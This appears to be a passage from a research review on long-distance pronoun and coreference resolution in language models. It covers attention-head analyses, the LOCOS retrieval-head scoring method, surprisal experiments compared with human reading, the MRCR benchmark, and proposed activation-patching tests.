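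They tested all 144 attention heads of BERT-base on 622 such pairs. Heads in the highest layers linked the pairs most strongly, and six heads did so fairly consistently at different distances. Overall, attention between the two expressions weakened with distance and was weakest when they were 6 to 10 sentences apart. BERT's input limit prevented tests beyond 10 sentences.

Part of the decline may come from the softmax. In the earlier example of a head at "she", Mary had a weight of 0.43 when eight other tokens had a score of 0. With 100 more such tokens, her weight falls to about 0.06. Pandit and Hou kept all the sentences between the two expressions, so more distant pairs also had more tokens sharing the attention. They mention normalising by sentence length, which may correct some of this. They also ran a version without the intervening sentences but didn't break its results down by distance.

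The result is now mostly of historical interest, because BERT can process only about 512 tokens at a time and only 23% of the pairs were more than two sentences apart.

Current models handle much longer texts with the help of retrieval heads, which fetch information from far back in the context. An earlier method found these heads by checking whether the token a head attends to most is the token the model writes next. This works if the model copies a word, but a head that connects "she" with "Mary" has to match two different words. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, developed a method called LOCOS that doesn't require the words to match. It measures how much a head raises the logit of the right answer by attending to position $j$:

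$$\phi_j = a_j\, u_y^\top W_O\, v_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the value vector and $W_O$ the head's output matrix. The vector $u_y$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of the answer $y$. In the paper's example, the answer is "Yuki" and two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower". Ranking by attention would wrongly favour the head that has a weight of 0.30 but contributes almost nothing to "Yuki" over the one that has a weight of only 0.08 but contributes 1.3.

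A head's score is the sum of its contributions from the passage that contains the answer, minus the average contribution from passages of the same length elsewhere in the text. The subtraction removes heads that favour the answer wherever they attend.

The tests covered six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 families. In the main task, a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens contains one relevant fact, and the question about it shares few or no words with that fact. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 top-ranked heads lowered the score for overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0. Disabling the 50 heads that the earlier method ranked highest lowered it only to 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference. The model could still recall facts from training and do arithmetic about as well as before, so the damage was fairly specific to retrieval. In the largest Gemma model, however,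 ranking heads by attention alone identified more damaging sets of 20 and 50 heads.

None of these tasks tests what a pronoun refers to. The same ablation would be easy to run on pronouns, for instance with texts ending in "The pronoun she refers to the" and the antecedent close by or thousands of tokens back. If the 50 heads matter only for the distant antecedent, models use different heads for near and far links.

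### Surprise, understanding and distractors

Psychologists have long known that readers slow down when an expression refers to something many sentences back. *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on texts from experiments on this effect: GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Mistral models with 7 and 24 billion parameters. In place of reading time, it used surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the next token. A probability of 1/4 means a surprisal of 2 bits, and 1/16 means 4 bits.

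The first experiment used 16 texts in which the antecedent came 5.6 or 15.2 sentences earlier on average. In all five models, surprisal was higher at the longer distance and lower when the title drew attention to the antecedent. But Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Mistral model were at ceiling on questions about the antecedent, so they could still find it at the longer distance. Related words become less predictable as they get further apart, so higher surprisal doesn't necessarily mean the model has trouble with the reference.

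A second experiment used 19 texts and kept the antecedent about 15 sentences back, but varied how far the story moved in time and space. In one text, a mechanic kicks a metal chair and then drives home for a tool, which takes either 10 minutes or 2 hours. The text later refers to the chair as "the metal furniture". Only Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B showed the full pattern expected from human readers, with the lowest surprisal for short and nearby trips and the highest for long and distant ones.

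The third experiment added a distractor, such as a wooden desk. People take longer to connect "the metal furniture" with the chair if the distractor is also a typical piece of furniture. Among the models, only GPT-2-XL showed signs of this interference in its surprisal. In the technician texts, however, one sentence about someone else sharply lowered accuracy. These results need not conflict, because "metal" rules out a wooden desk, whereas "she" could refer to a second woman. The furniture result is therefore no reason to expect weak interference between people.

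Zhang and colleagues had too few texts for significance tests. The second and third experiments also used noun phrases rather than pronouns, so at most the first provides direct evidence about "she".

Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, also compared surprisal with human reading times, but over longer stretches of text. They gave GPT-2 between 1 and 1,023 tokens of context, and its surprisal generally predicted reading times best with 500 to 1,000 tokens. They disrupted the coreference chains by replacing mentions of recurring entities with pronouns, so that "Blue Throat stayed where he was" became "he stayed where he was". This reduced the predictive power of surprisal by 16.5% to 42.4% at the maximum context length, depending on the dataset and the measure of reading time, but made almost no difference with 10 or fewer tokens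 of context.

Replacing words might do damage even if coreference doesn't matter, so Kajikawa and colleagues also replaced a similar number of words for entities that occur only once. In the longer texts, this usually did less damage than replacing words for recurring entities. But the control doesn't isolate coreference, because a repeated name helps predict its next occurrence even for a model that only looks for repeated words, and replacing the name removes this help too. The experiment shows that information about recurring entities matters over hundreds of tokens, but not that GPT-2 links each "he" to its antecedent.

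Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Context Gaps*, made the opposite change to improve answers about long documents. Their method uses a separate system to find the coreference chains, then replaces the mentions in each chain, including pronouns, with one informative expression. They report a gain of 3.61% with GPT-4. This suggests that references make long texts harder for models, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from pronouns, because the method also makes names and noun phrases uniform.

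### Finding the antecedent and using it

Distant information can be available to a model without determining its answer. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tested whether a cue early in a long text could override the usual reading of a multiword expression. Models could often identify the cue when asked about it directly, yet still chose the usual reading. With pronouns, a model might correctly identify a technician's pronoun as "they" when asked, yet still write "he" several pages later. The test added filler between the cue and the expression, which increased both the distance between them and the length of the whole text, so it can't separate the effects of distance and length.

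*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) found a related problem with real pronouns. It tested more than 40 combinations of models and prompts on whether "they" in Reddit comments was plural, generic or about one specific person. For 34 comments, Hartmann judged that the answer depended on the surrounding thread. On these, GPT-5 did better without access to the thread than in either of two runs with access. In one of the runs with access, GPT-5 opened the thread for 106 comments in the full set. Its accuracy was 84% on those comments and 94% on the rest.

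The ten-point gap is hard to interpret because the model may have opened the thread for the harder comments. The comparison on the same 34 comments avoids this problem, but the sample is small. A thread also adds candidate antecedents along with useful information. The newer Kimi K3 reached 94.5% on the main set of comments with optional access to the thread, so the difficulty may not apply to the best current models.

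### Lost in the middle

Liu and colleagues also mention that models have trouble finding key passages in the middle of long contexts, an effect widely called "lost in the middle". Positional retrieval is similarly weak in the middle of long lists, but this similarity doesn't show that the two effects have the same cause.

For pronouns, the effect probably matters less often than its name suggests. When a left-to-right model processes a "she" halfway through a novel, the second half isn't available yet, so an antecedent one sentence back is near the end of the available text, not in the middle. The effect could still matter if the nearest mention of Mary is thousands of tokens back, or if someone asks at the end of the novel who a particular "she" in the middle was. In the second case, the model may fail to find the sentence again even if it connected "she" with Mary correctly when it first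 processed it.

### Benchmarks with "coreference" in their name

Multi-Round Co-reference Resolution (MRCR), a widely used long-context test, doesn't test pronouns. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) describes OpenAI's public version. The model gets a long artificial conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as asking for a riddle about cars. At the end, the model might have to reproduce the sixth riddle about cars, preceded by a given string of characters. The score depends on how closely the text matches the original riddle.

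In MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), a model asked for "the sixth riddle about cars" has to find the riddles about cars and keep them in order. The name isn't entirely wrong, because the phrase does refer to an earlier text, but the phrase itself identifies which text, unlike a pronoun such as "she". MRCR is therefore closer to the experiments on retrieving one of twenty entities than to pronoun resolution. The name can mislead, however, and the *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a new language model, describes MRCR as a test of whether a model can resolve coreferences across a long context.

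LongtoNotes, the French novels and the datasets in the 2026 shared task all contain pronouns with annotated antecedents. In the novels, pronouns make up 75% of the mentions. But an average score on such a dataset mostly reflects short links. To test how well models handle distant antecedents, researchers would have to report separate results for the few pronouns whose nearest antecedent is far away.

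### One long link or many short ones?

Mąka and colleagues' translation experiments provide some causal evidence about antecedents in earlier sentences. Forcing a decoder head to attend to the antecedent improved pronoun accuracy with up to three preceding sentences. Three sentences is still a short distance, and these interventions don't show whether information about the antecedent reaches the pronoun through the mentions in between.

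A more direct test could use a story about Mary and Anna with a pronoun in the middle, "She was tired", and another at the end. The sentence before the middle pronoun would make it refer to Mary in one version and Anna in the other. Researchers would copy the vector at the middle "she" from the Anna version into the Mary version and ask the model who the final "she" is. If the answer changes from Mary to Anna, the model uses the middle pronoun as a relay between the name and the final pronoun. If the answer stays the same, researchers could block attention from the final "she" and the words after it to the name "Mary", to see whether the model depends on the distant name instead.

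The same test could separate the effects of the number of intervening tokens, other possible antecedents and repeated mentions. The text between the two pronouns would have the same length in three versions, but one would describe a landscape, another would introduce other women, and the third would keep mentioning Mary. Lengthening only the landscape description would then show the effect of distance alone.
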